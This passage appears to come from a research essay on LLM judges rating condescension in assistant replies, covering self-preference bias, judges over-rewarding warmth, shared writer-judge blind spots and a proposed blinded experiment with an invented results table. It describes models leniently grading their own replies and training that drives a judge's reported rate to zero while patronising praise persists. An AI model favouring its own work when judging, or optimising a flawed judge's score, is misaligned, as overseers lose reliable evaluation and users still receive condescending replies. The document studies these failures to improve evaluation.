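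Newer studies support the more favourable part of this evidence. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), LLM judges agreed well with clinically trained raters (kappas of 0.63 to 0.72) on how far replies soothed people, reframed their problems or endorsed their views. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.60 to 0.75 for four aspects of empathy. The two lowest correlations were for the aspects on which human raters also agreed least. None of these aspects is a measure of condescension.

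LLM judges can sometimes detect obvious condescension. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* looked closely at three scenarios in which a model playing an old person used pet names, and in all three an LLM judge preferred the reply written without the role. But pet names are easy to spot, and the researchers had picked these scenarios because the replies differed most from those written without the role.

LLM judges may also notice warmth but give it too much credit. In one comparison in *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven people and every language model with an opinion agreed that one reply was warmer and the other more direct. Fifteen of 21 models preferred the warmer reply overall, while four of the seven people preferred the direct one. This is a single example with a narrow human majority, but it is consistent with *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which notes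 that sentiment and length can both sway LLM judges. The reply to the retired judge is cheerful throughout, which might lead an LLM judge to rate it more favorably.

### Grading their own family

Language models also tend to favour their own writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this by looking only at criteria that a reply had failed:

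self-preference = rate of wrongly passing its own replies ÷ rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' replies

A ratio of 1 means the judge shows no favouritism, though it may be lenient with everyone. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54, so it was about 54% more likely to excuse a failure of its own. Not every model favoured itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.93, which is not clearly different from 1, and Llama 4 Maverick was harder on itself, at 0.71.

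The effect was stronger for criteria about communication than about accuracy, and stronger for criteria that describe a fault than a virtue. "The reply talks down to the user" concerns communication and describes a fault, so it may be an especially bad criterion for a model to apply to its own reply. Asking whether the reply explains the clause in full would probably be safer. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) similarly suggests that models may rate the empathy of their own medical replies higher than people do.

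The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) found that the politeness of the instructions can change how severe a judge is, although that judge was rating the relevance of search results. A developer could word the same question about tone five ways and count how many verdicts change. A pass means little if many of them do. Few changes would suggest that the judge is consistent, but *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) warns that consistent judges can still disagree with people.

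### When the writer and the judge share a blind spot

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 replies and the recipients find 100 of them condescending. Sixty contain pet names, and the other forty praise people for asking ordinary questions. An LLM judge trained on text similar to the assistant's training data flags every pet name but classifies the praise as friendly, so it labels 6% of replies condescending when the true figure is 10%.

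The developer then trains the assistant until the rate the judge reports falls to zero, but forty people in every thousand still get patronising praise. If the judge also gives friendly replies higher scores, training could increase this praise without raising the reported rate.

Using several LLM judges helps if they make different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel reduced self-preference but did not remove it. A panel cannot reveal a mistake that all its members make. For the medical conversations, the researchers had to use a majority vote of five models as the right answer. If all five classified "super question" as respectful, a judge that disagreed would have been marked wrong.

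Contreras found a possible example of shared bias. On a trait that covers adapting to users and engaging with them, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference could be partly chance, because there were only 25 models. Still, a developer who checked the self-descriptions only against LLM judges would have trusted them far too much.

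The obvious outside check is to ask the people who received the replies. Experts are a poor substitute, at least for judging how a reply felt. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, agreement between experts and support-seekers was only 0.11 on the qualities both rated. Agreement between crowdworkers and support-seekers was higher, at 0.33, though perhaps only because both groups rated generously.

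These ratings would miss some problems, such as flattery that people regret only later, so researchers would also need follow-up ratings and raters who know each person's situation. Guo and Wolfe used people in a more limited way for OpenAI's test. They checked its marking notes against invented replies that humans had labelled. This check can catch a badly written note, but not a kind of condescension that nobody thought to include.

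### The missing experiment

In a direct test, several current models would answer questions from people whom assistants might talk down to, such as older people, disabled people and people writing in a second language. The people who asked, and others from the same group, would rate each reply for condescension without knowing which model wrote it. These human ratings are essential because, as *Play Favorites* (2025) explains, a model may rate its own replies more highly simply because they are better.

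Each model would then judge its own replies and other models' replies that people had found equally condescending. Half the time the researchers would tell it truthfully who wrote the reply, and half the time they would tell it the opposite. They would include plenty of respectful replies to measure false alarms. Two invented sets of results show why the false labels matter:

| Condescending replies found, out of 100 | Own reply, labelled as its own | Own reply, labelled as another's | Another's reply, labelled as its own | Another's reply, labelled as another's |
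|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Model B | 40 | 40 | 70 | 70 |

Model A is lenient whenever a reply is labeled as its own, so the developer could largely solve the problem by hiding who wrote each reply. Model B misses condescension in its own style regardless of the label, so the developer would need a different judge, preferably one that people had tested on that style.

To test revising, the researchers would ask each model to improve its condescending replies, first without naming the fault and then using the principle about respect and dignity. The people who asked the questions would compare the new versions with the old ones. To test writing, the researchers would have the models answer similar new questions without mentioning tone. If a model could find 70% of its condescending replies but kept writing them as often as before, a developer could still have it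 check each reply before sending it. That would keep most of them from reaching the retired judge, though answers would take slightly longer.
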